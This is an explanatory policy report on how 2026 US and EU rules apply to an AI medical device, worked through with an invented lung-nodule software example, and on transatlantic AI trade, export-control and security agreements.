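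## 2026: one AI medical device under US and EU law

Makers of AI medical devices, unlike most companies that use AI to develop medicines, will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as EU device law. Two changes in 2026 affected how much of their work device makers can reuse between the US and the EU. In February, the FDA adopted an international quality standard that European device makers already used widely. In July, the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for device makers by another year, but it rejected the industry's request to regulate AI devices through device law alone. By December, EU legislators were considering that request again as part of a revision of device law.

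### A common quality standard

ISO 13485 sets out how a device company should control design, suppliers, production, complaints and corrections. The FDA's old rules covered much the same subjects in different terms, so a company selling in both markets had to show that its procedures met both. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated the 2016 edition of the standard. When the FDA adopted the rule in 2024, it estimated it would save the industry more than $500 million a year.

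ISO 13485 is now part of binding US law but remains voluntary in the EU. Because it is a harmonised standard under the MDR, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity there. The FDA does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of its own inspection, and it kept some extra requirements, such as those on complaint records and labelling. A company can therefore write one quality manual for both markets but should still expect separate checks.

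The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets one audit serve the regulators of the US, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan. The FDA uses the reports in place of most routine inspections. The EU is only an observer, but notified bodies may consider the reports when planning their own follow-up audits.

### What the EU changed in July

The EU made its changes through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 July. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Legislators delayed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because the standards and the bodies needed to check compliance were not ready. The Commission had wanted to tie the date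 to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A fixed date lets companies plan, but the duties will apply even if the standards are still not ready.

Medical devices stayed under both the AI Act and EU medical device law. An annex to the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR and IVDR, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products covered by the laws in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU writes equivalent requirements into the product law instead. Parliament had proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B. The final text moved only the machinery law, and the Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery rules in time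 for August 2028.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which matters for AI inside a larger product. A component meets the definition if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates routine steps does not meet it, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a CT scanner, AI that reconstructs the image would probably be a safety component, because a faulty image could hide a tumour, while AI that arranges the radiologist's screen probably would not.

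The law firm Taylor Wessing welcomes the new definition as a way to exclude purely ancillary features. But the definition does not help makers of standalone diagnostic software, because software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, whether or not it is a component of another product.

Those makers may gain more from the Commission's new power to reduce specific AI Act requirements where device law already provides equivalent or higher protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. Risk management seems a plausible candidate because the MDR already covers it in detail, while automatic logging is less likely because the MDR has no comparable rule.

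The Commission must adopt these limits by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by three months. Limits adopted on the last permitted day could take effect as late as February 2028, six months before the duties do, so a company that waits to see which duties remain would have little time to meet them.

Finally, the amendment clarified that a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model in the EU before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. All the duties then apply, including a conformity assessment. This spares makers from recertifying old products immediately, but gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant changes to the software. That incentive is doubtful for AI, because unchanged software can lose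 accuracy over time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2026 | FDA quality rules incorporate ISO 13485 |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Act amendment enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on fitting AI Act duties into existing risk and quality systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to limit duplicate duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
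| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI devices |

The notified bodies may become a bottleneck. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counted 51 of them under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. Transition periods for many older devices end in December 2027 or December 2028, so they will still be certifying those devices while they learn to assess AI.

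### An invented product: classification and route to market

Suppose a small American company has developed software that marks suspected lung nodules on CT scans. Nodules are small growths, a few of which turn out to be early cancers. A radiologist reads every scan and decides what to do about each mark. The company wants to sell the software in the US and the EU. The test results below are invented for this example.

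In the US, the software is a medical device because it analyses medical images. Similar products are already on sale, so it would probably be in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and need 510(k) clearance. To get that, the company would have to show the FDA that its software is substantially equivalent to one of those products.

In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the MDR, determines the software's class. Its Rule 11 places software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A missed nodule could delay cancer treatment and a false mark could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, so this software would probably be in class IIb, the second-highest of four. Software in either class must be assessed by a notified body, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

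The FDA would review the application itself, normally without inspecting the company first. The European notified body would audit the quality system and assess the technical documentation before issuing a certificate. From August 2028, the notified body would also check compliance with the AI Act in the same procedure, so the company would not need a second certificate from a different body. The company would also have to appoint a representative in the EU and translate its instructions.

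Neither decision counts in the other market, because the 1998 device annex never came into use. The company could show its FDA clearance to the notified body as background, but could not use it to skip the assessment.

The AI Act does let the company keep its evidence in one European file, by adding what the Act requires to the technical documentation and quality system it already keeps for the MDR. Smaller companies will also be able to document the AI on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. According to the Commission, small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of Europe's device industry.

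### Clinical evidence and data

For this kind of software, the FDA generally looks for two kinds of test. One measures how well the software finds nodules on its own. The other measures whether radiologists find more nodules when they read the same scans with the software than without it.

Suppose 16 radiologists read 300 scans and find 78% of the nodules without the software and 87% with it. The company could submit this study in both markets. It would also give the notified body a plan for collecting more clinical data after launch and a clinical evaluation that compares the software with current medical practice. The notified body might ask whether the results hold for European patients and hospitals.

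That question is reasonable even if scanners and patients' lungs are the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Suppose the software marks 90% of scans that contain a nodule and wrongly marks 20% of those that do not. If a share p of all scans contain a nodule, the share of marked scans that really contain one is:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p))

In an American screening programme for heavy smokers where 30% of scans contain a nodule, about 66% of the scans the software marked would contain one. In a European hospital that ran the software on every chest scan, with nodules on only 10% of them, the figure would be about 33%. The software would be equally accurate by the usual measures in both places, but the European radiologists would see two false alarms for every correct mark and might start to ignore the marks. A study from the American screening programme could not show whether they would.

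The AI Act's data rules have no direct American counterpart. Under Article 10, data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical setting where people will use the system. The FDA also asks about representative data, but it does so when it reviews a particular application rather than under a general rule for AI. If the company records the hospital, scanner, age and sex for every scan from the start, it can use one dataset to answer both sets of questions.

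Sharing the data may be harder than collecting them. The July amendment lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not do. But they must keep the data secure, delete them once they have corrected the bias, and not send them to other parties. A company that relied on this permission to test its software on European patients could put the resulting error rates in its FDA application, but it apparently could not send the FDA the individual records. For an FDA reviewer to rerun the analysis, the company would need data collected on another legal basis.

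The company may also have built its software on another firm's model. Under the amended Act, the two firms must agree in writing on the information and technical access the device maker needs to comply. An American device maker has to negotiate these terms without a comparable federal rule.

### Human oversight, logs and monitoring

The AI Act requires the company to design the software so that people can oversee it. Users must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop using it and notice automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The nodule software could meet much of this by letting radiologists read the scan before they see any marks, dismiss marks with one click and see a warning when a scan is of poor quality. The FDA would want to see usability tests of the same features, so one design and one set of tests should serve both markets.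 The reader study is also evidence that the combination of radiologist and software works.

Logging is mainly a European requirement. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. For each scan, the nodule software could store the time, the software version, the marks it made and whether the radiologist dismissed them. Providers and hospitals generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The FDA has no general logging rule for AI, though it expects device makers to be able to detect and record security events. The company could build the European version and sell it everywhere, which would give American hospitals a more useful product.

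Both regulators also expect the company to investigate complaints and report serious harm, but the European duties are broader. The MDR requires a plan for monitoring the software and, for a class IIb device, a safety report at least once a year. The company must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient died. The FDA generally allows 30 days and does not require a monitoring plan for every Class II device. The AI Act requires its own monitoring plan, which the company can combine with the MDR plan.

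The AI Act already avoids most duplication in incident reporting. Because the MDR covers physical harm, device makers have to report under the Act only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the nodule software missed a cancer, the company would report it under the MDR alone, but if the software missed cancers more often in one ethnic group, the company might have to report under both laws.

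### Planned updates

The company expects to retrain its software every year on scans from new machines. In the US, it can use a predetermined change control plan for these updates. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar but much less detailed provision.

| | FDA change control plan | AI Act rule on changes determined in advance |
|---|---|---|
| When it is available | Since December 2022 | For devices, in practice from August 2028 |
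| Who reviews the changes | FDA | Notified body |
| Systems covered | AI devices, whether they update automatically or the maker retrains them | Systems that "continue to learn" after sale, though the Act's definition of a substantial modification suggests that other planned changes qualify too |
| Contents | Description of changes, protocol for making and testing them, impact assessment | Description of changes and of the technical measures that keep the system compliant; no detailed format |
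| Effect | No new application for updates within the plan | The change is not a "substantial modification", so it needs no new assessment under the AI Act |
| Main limit | Valid only in the US | Does not switch off the MDR's own rules on changes |

The European rule is limited because, as the last row shows, a company might still need a notified body's approval under the MDR for a planned change that the body had already accepted under the AI Act. The proposed revision of device law contains simpler rules on changes that could remove some of this difficulty, and MedTech Europe (2026), the European device industry's association, supports them.

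It would make sense for the company to write one plan in the FDA's format, which is more demanding on paper, and submit it to both the FDA and the notified body. The two could still accept different changes. If the FDA accepted annual retraining but the notified body accepted only updates for new scanners, the company would have to maintain two versions of the software, with separate test results and complaint records. After a few years, evidence from American patients might be of little use in assessing the version in European hospitals.

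If the company launched in the EU in June 2028, the rule on existing designs would exempt it from the high-risk duties until it changed the design significantly. The AI Act's preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. It is unclear whether a yearly retraining would qualify, because the notified body would have assessed the original software only under the MDR and would not have reviewed planned changes under the AI Act. A cautious company would assume that its first major retraining after August 2028 brings it fully under the Act.

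### What the company can reuse

| Item | Result | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Separate | Apply the FDA's product classes and the MDR's Rule 11; high-risk status under the AI Act follows from the need for a notified body |
| Route to market | Separate | Apply to the FDA and to a notified body |
| Quality system | Needs an addition | Use ISO 13485 for both, then add the FDA's extra requirements and the AI Act's procedures, for example on data management |
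| Clinical evidence | Needs an addition | Reuse the tests and reader study; add a European clinical evaluation and perhaps European scans |
| Data governance | Needs an addition | Keep one documented dataset; show that it meets Article 10 and represents European patients |
| Human oversight | Done once | Design to the AI Act's requirements and use the same usability tests in both applications |
| Logging | Done once | Build to the AI Act's requirements |
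| Planned updates | Separate | Draft one plan, but obtain acceptance from each side |
| Monitoring | Needs an addition | Collect the data once; write European plans and reports, and meet different reporting deadlines |

The company can use most of the same engineering in both markets, but the legal decisions remain separate. It saves the most by designing for the stricter requirement from the start, which adds a few fields to its records. If it turns to Europe only after its American launch, it may have to rebuild its dataset and rerun its tests.

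Reliable cost figures cover only parts of the process. The FDA's standard fee for a 510(k) application was $26,067 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, with a discount for small businesses. Notified bodies set their own fees. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That estimate is a poor basis for the company's budget because legislators later changed the text considerably and a medical device needs more evidence than an average system. A new study with radiologists, if either side asked for one, could easily cost more than all of these combined.

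### Harmonised standards for the AI Act

The company's European costs will also depend on standards that were still overdue in 2026. The July amendment gives the "delayed availability of standards" as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards at the Commission's request. In October 2025, it released a draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, for public comment. This was the first of the main standards to reach that stage. Others will cover risk management, data, bias, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

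The committee has adopted some ISO/IEC standards directly, including the one on concepts and terminology. It decided to write European standards for quality and risk management because the existing ISO/IEC texts mainly help an organisation manage its own objectives and risks. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which can occur even when a company manages its own risks well.

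This reasoning is sound, but it creates more work for American companies. For medical devices, Europe adopted ISO 13485 and its companion on risk management, ISO 14971, and added annexes that relate them to EU law, so a company could work to the same core text in both markets. Under the AI Act, a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have a useful start but will still have to compare its procedures with a separate European standard. The FDA could recognise the European standards too, though it would have little reason to if they mostly helped companies comply with a law that the US does not have.

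The amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that each cover both the AI Act and a product law. For the nodule software, a joint standard could explain how to meet both the MDR and the AI Act. But these joint standards should build on the harmonised AI standards, so they would be hard to finish first. If neither kind of standard is ready in time, the company will have no presumption of conformity unless the Commission adopts common specifications instead.

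### The dispute over device law

On 16 December 2025, before the EU had settled the AI Act amendment, the Commission proposed a wider revision of the MDR and IVDR (COM(2025) 1023). The Commission's evaluation found that the regulations had made devices safer but at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, also mentions administrative bottlenecks. The proposal would move both regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Legislators declined to make that move in the July amendment, but the separate proposal remained under consideration.

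MedTech Europe wants the EU to apply AI requirements through device law alone. It called the revision a "key milestone" in *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025). The industry argues that the MDR already requires risk management, clinical evidence, an outside assessment and monitoring. If a second law covers the same subjects in different words, companies have to explain the same work twice, and notified bodies need a second designation to check it. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU institutions, also welcomed the Commission's effort to simplify device law, by 191 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. That vote was on the revision as a whole, so it is weak evidence of support for the change to AI.

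The testing industry disagrees, and its international association, TIC Council, wants devices kept within the AI Act. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on 3 December 2026 that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Supporters can point to duties in the Act that the MDR does not spell out, such as those on training data and automatic logs. They can also cite the preamble to the July amendment, in which legislators described the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them".

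Both sides have money at stake, since device makers pay for the assessments that many testing organisations sell. A duty to test for bias would protect patients about equally well under the AI Act or the MDR, provided that it was equally strict and a competent body checked it. The main question is therefore whether device law would contain such duties by the time the AI Act stopped applying directly. For machinery, legislators set a deadline for adding them. Taylor Wessing expects the outcome for devices to depend on the final text, the Commission's follow-up rules and the standards.

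Changing the risk classes could have a similar effect without amending the AI Act. If legislators moved some diagnostic software into the lowest class, its makers would no longer need a notified body, and the software would generally stop being high-risk. The classification rules therefore matter as much as the clause on AI when comparing the final text with present law.

By early December, both legislators were moving towards the Commission's proposal. Parliament's public health committee adopted a position on 3 December that largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their common position in the Council on 8 December. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of that position but criticised weaker safety requirements for AI, which suggests that the Council also accepted some relaxation.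 The association proposed lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone.

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text. Until they do, the nodule software's maker has to prepare for both laws to apply from August 2028. Careful data records and a good logging system would be useful under either outcome. Work that serves only the AI Act, such as a separate set of cross-references for the notified body, can wait.

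### Room for foreign decisions

The Commission's main aims in the revision are to simplify the rules, reduce paperwork and make certification cheaper and more predictable. Notified bodies would still be in charge of conformity assessment, so an FDA clearance would not become a European approval. A notified body could rely on a foreign regulator's work only as part of its own assessment. For example, it might give weight to the FDA's review of the reader study, or to a report from the single audit programme, and then ask fewer questions of its own.

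Even this limited reliance would be difficult to organise. The FDA publishes only a summary of its review, so the company would have to supply the underlying evidence. The FDA also judges whether a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, while the notified body judges whether it meets the EU's safety and performance requirements. The FDA's finding would therefore be useful evidence for the notified body, but could not replace its assessment. For the FDA to rely on EU assessments, it would have to decide how far to trust each of 51 notified bodies, much as it once had to assess Europe's drug inspectorates country by country.

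Moving AI devices into Section B could make such cooperation somewhat easier, because American and European officials would then both regulate them mainly through device law, which they already discuss in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. The FDA would not have to form a view on the AI Act's broader duties to protect fundamental rights. But if the EU copied those duties into the MDR, this difference between the two systems would remain.

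## 2025 to 2026: trade deals, access to frontier models and proposed agreements

While drug and device regulators worked on shared principles, American and European leaders increasingly treated AI as a matter of trade and national security. From August 2025 they negotiated over chips, export controls and supply chains, and in June 2026 they negotiated over whether Europeans could use the most capable American models. The texts they produced contain almost nothing about testing models or limiting the harm they can do.

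### The trade framework of August 2025

On 21 August 2025, the US and the EU published a framework for a trade agreement, mainly to settle a dispute over tariffs. The framework is not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out, but both sides meant it to guide later negotiations. Several of the 19 points in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) affect AI.

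The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the US would try to make such exports easier.

The two sides promised more technical cooperation between American and European standards bodies and easier conformity assessment in additional industrial sectors, but did not name AI among those sectors.

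The US and the EU were more specific about cybersecurity. The EU reaffirmed that American assessment bodies can act as notified bodies for radio equipment under the 1998 mutual recognition agreement, including for its cybersecurity requirements. A maker of Wi-Fi security cameras could therefore have an American body check its cameras against those EU rules. The arrangement would not cover the AI Act's requirements if the cameras contained high-risk AI. The two sides also committed to negotiating a separate mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity.

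The US and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which large online services would pay to telecoms operators, and both sides ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions. The framework did not define "unjustified" or mention the AI Act, so American officials can argue that the Act is such a barrier, and European officials can reply that the framework did not change the law.

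### June 2026: access withdrawn and restored

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic also cut off Americans to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

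The government cited national security. Mythos can search large amounts of code for unknown security flaws and combine them, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The order's literal wording also covered foreign safety testers, including most staff of UK AISI and the EU's AI Office, so the US could have ended their access to a model without cancelling any testing agreement.

Five days later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised the subject at the G7 summit in Evian, France, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the audience. She said the US and the EU "need to be strong partners" in AI because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* also reported that the EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, before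 the suspension. If American and European banks run the same software, they share its flaws, and the side without the best model for finding those flaws may well fix them later.

In *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, 李 relayed an American media report of 25 June that Washington had formally proposed a joint declaration on an AI partnership to the EU. The one-page draft had three strands: "pro-innovation" regulation, cooperation on developing and exporting AI technology, and joint action to promote investment. It also stressed the minerals, energy and chip factories that AI depends on. None of the strands concerned testing models or reporting accidents.

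EU ambassadors discussed the proposal that week. Some member states worried that the US would use the partnership to promote its own AI products. The two sides do not seem to have signed the draft.

On the same day, after months of internal deliberation, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on supply chains for AI and other new technologies, according to MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026).

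The US lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, which restored European access. Anthropic and the administration then continued with a plan to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, and Europeans had signed no agreement that would prevent it from doing so.

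An EU delegation was in the US at the time to work out the scope of a new technology dialogue, which was expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, set one condition: "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation."

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. In the declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the members affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. According to passages in the Lokmat Times, they want fewer "excessive dependencies", action against dumping, and protection of sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". "Security" here means that a rival cannot steal a technology or cut off its supply, so a model could meet that standard and still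 help a user build a weapon.

The members also promise to "endeavour to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The EU signed this less than two weeks after losing access to two of the leading models. Because the members promise only to try, the EU would have no grounds for complaint if it lost access again.

The EU joined partly because the Commission thought joint entry would prevent a split among its members. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper by Calcara and Meyers (2026) for the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that Sweden and Greece had already signed up by April. The Netherlands hesitated to join an American initiative that bypassed the EU, and France held back for longer than most large countries.

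By the summer, Pax Silica had 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the main criticisms, which are that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the US, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Thirty-five economies signed a separate declaration on AI in June. It committed them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). An EU country that signed such a declaration would still have to apply the AI Act.

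In August, the US was preparing to warn the 35 signatories that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to a leaked draft letter described in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," American officials wrote. China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and only Kazakhstan belonged to both camps. The rule would hinder safety work, because a government that wants to compare notes on dangerous models has reason to talk to everyone who builds them.

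### The November declaration

On 15 November 2026, a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department lists ten countries: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, instead described a nine-government accord.

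Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the ten governments agreed to identify and protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The governments also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

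The last group could become relevant to AI safety if it takes up the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. EU law already requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect them against theft, so American and European officials could agree on this subject without first settling their differences over regulation.

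It is uncertain how much the groups will do. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the declaration does not settle implementation, federal funding or public oversight. In March, the State Department had announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but it still needed to work with Congress on the money.

The EU did not sign. Three days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy. Vague definitions could themselves threaten that autonomy. If "sensitive technologies" can include knowledge, a European government might come under pressure to restrict research or exports because of a definition it did not write. The terminology also matters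 legally, since the AI Act's duties apply to "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models", and EU law has no category for superintelligence.

China objected for other reasons. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

| Text | Main subjects | Duty to make AI safer | Position in early December 2026 |
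|---|---|---|---|
| US-EU trade framework, August 2025 | Tariffs, chips, standards, digital barriers | None | Published; not legally binding |
| US draft of an AI partnership, June 2026 | Pro-innovation regulation, technology exports, investment | None | Apparently unsigned |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Supply chains, access for trusted partners | None | EU joined in June 2026 |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection of technologies and infrastructure | None, though one working group covers security | Ten signatories, without the EU |

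### European dependence and American complaints

Europeans have good reasons to fear dependence on American technology. Calcara and Meyers put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 4%. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026) report in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* that nearly every AI infrastructure project in Europe uses hardware from the American company Nvidia, and that Europe also relies on American models and cloud services. A hospital or bank that builds its work around an American model can lose access to it overnight, as customers of Anthropic did in June.

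This fear predates Donald Trump's return to office. Under the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", some EU members, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, faced stricter limits on buying advanced chips than others. EU leaders worried that the rule would undermine their single market. Giambertoni calls European scepticism "neither irrational nor hostile" and attributes it to years of unequal dependence.

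The American complaints also deserve to be taken seriously. Most developers of frontier models are American, so the AI Act's strictest duties on models fall mainly on companies whose home country has no vote on EU law. To people in Washington, Europe can seem to be regulating an industry it failed to build. Trump told Axios that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially". Blablová and colleagues are otherwise fairly positive about Europe's position, but they also find that AI adoption there is slow and private investment is scarce.

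Americans' second complaint is about security. If the US restricts exports of a technology to China and a European company sells it there instead, American firms lose sales and China still gets the technology. Calcara and Meyers report that ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, earned a growing share of its revenue in China while the US was pressing for tighter controls. They advise the EU to recognise American concerns that some member states do less than others to monitor and enforce controls.

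Neither side's case is as strong as its politicians suggest. The AI Act applies to European developers as well as American ones, and many other laws also add to companies' compliance costs. The Trump administration objects to European regulation but has built what Axios calls an "ad-hoc licensing regime" of its own. In June, OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of government concerns. Developers can read the AI Act before they train a model, but they may not learn of an export directive until they receive the letter.

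Europe also has some power over the US. American chip designers depend on ASML's machines, on German lenses and on research at IMEC in Belgium. Calcara and Meyers argue that Europe struggles to use this leverage collectively because export controls touch on national security, where member states guard their own authority.

### The White House accord and EU duties

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It is the nearest thing to a common federal standard for American frontier developers, but it has no legal force. The EU can fine the same companies up to 3% of their global turnover for breaking its rules (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026).

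The two sets of promises and duties still overlap enough to compare. The last column of the table below lists what a US-EU agreement could plausibly align without changing either side's law.

| Subject | White House accord | EU duties for models with systemic risk | What an agreement could align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Internal controls | Assess and reduce systemic risks | A shared list of threat scenarios |
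| Testing | Outside audits, apparently by evaluators the company chooses | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Test methods and the records evaluators keep |
| Results | Companies can apparently keep them private | The AI Office can demand them | A common report format and rules on confidentiality |
| Penalties | None | Fines | Nothing |

A developer could send the AI Office the same audit report it commissions under the accord, if the evaluator followed the Network's method. But the AI Office might not trust an evaluator the developer picked and paid, and might ask for a second opinion. An agreement on what makes an evaluator independent would therefore help the developer more than another statement of shared values.

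Threat scenarios would be a sensible place to begin. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* bases its description of the European approach on Chris Canal, who has advised the EU and the UK and whose company, EquiStamp, evaluates AI. Researchers start with historical data on a threat such as biological weapons, then measure how much a model would help an attacker. The US relies more on companies' internal standards. According to Axios, governments are starting to converge on cyber risks, so a scenario about hacking would probably be easier to agree on than one about, for example, models that deceive their developers.

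The June directive points to the need for another agreement, on foreign access to models. The AI Office can require a developer to give it access to a model that is on the EU market. If the Commerce Department has forbidden the developer to give foreigners access, the developer cannot obey both. The US could solve this by exempting named evaluators and regulators from such orders, under agreed security rules. It could also promise a few weeks' notice before cutting off ordinary customers, although in an emergency it would presumably want to act at once.

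An agreement cannot replace the duties in the AI Act with the promises in the accord, because the Commission has ruled out bargaining over legislation and the White House could not bind the companies to EU-style duties without a statute. A non-binding agreement would also leave the laws of California and New York in place.

### Two assessments of what is possible

Giambertoni's July 2026 study for RAND examines which forms of cooperation would benefit the US in several possible futures. The CERRE paper by Calcara and Meyers examines the current obstacles to cooperation and reaches conclusions compatible with Giambertoni's.

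Giambertoni builds four scenarios based on whether most of the money in AI will go to general-purpose or specialised models, and how open the most advanced models will be. Only two kinds of cooperation are likely to be worthwhile in all four: work on evaluation, testing and compatible standards, and protecting the supply of chip-printing machines. Giambertoni recommends pursuing both now and delaying three other efforts until there are signs of how AI is developing, such as the gap in benchmark scores between proprietary and open-source models or the difference in profit margins between general and specialised providers.

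Testing would be useful in all of these circumstances. If the best models are open, American and European laboratories can each download the same model, but their results are comparable only if they test it in the same way. If the best models are closed, fewer laboratories get access, and the others need to understand the testers' methods to judge their reports. If general-purpose models dominate, both sides will examine the same few products. If the market favours specialised models, European firms would have more to sell, and compatible standards would help them and their American competitors sell in both markets.

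The argument is limited because a policy can help in every scenario but only slightly in each. A European government might also have its own reason to accept the same programme, such as to rely less on what American companies tell it about their models.

Calcara and Meyers identify three barriers to closer cooperation on AI and national security:

- **American policy is unpredictable.** In April 2025, the administration banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By July it had reversed the decision, reportedly in return for 15% of the sales. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% fee. Europeans cannot easily tell whether export controls are meant to protect security, help American industry or raise money, and they fear that the administration may use the controls as bargaining chips in its talks with China.
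- **The EU has no single position on China.** Washington is much more willing to treat China openly as a threat, while member states differ among themselves.
- **The US gives its allies' interests little weight.** Calcara and Meyers see this under Biden too, but think the second Trump administration has gone further by treating allies mainly as "export destinations".

The April paper considered a grand agreement on AI unfeasible. The EU's entry into Pax Silica two months later is consistent with that view, because the paper had described the initiative as one the US wanted Europeans to join rather than a forum for dialogue. The June access limits closely match the first and third barriers the paper identified.

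They recommend smaller steps instead: regular policy talks to avoid surprises, joint assessments of security risks, and closer contact between officials and companies. They also suggest starting with older types of chip, where both sides want to stop cheap Chinese supply from driving out other producers. This would build trust but would not directly improve AI safety. On AI safety, much like Giambertoni, they expect export controls to lose some of their effect as AI spreads through models and software, and cooperation on standards and monitoring to matter more.

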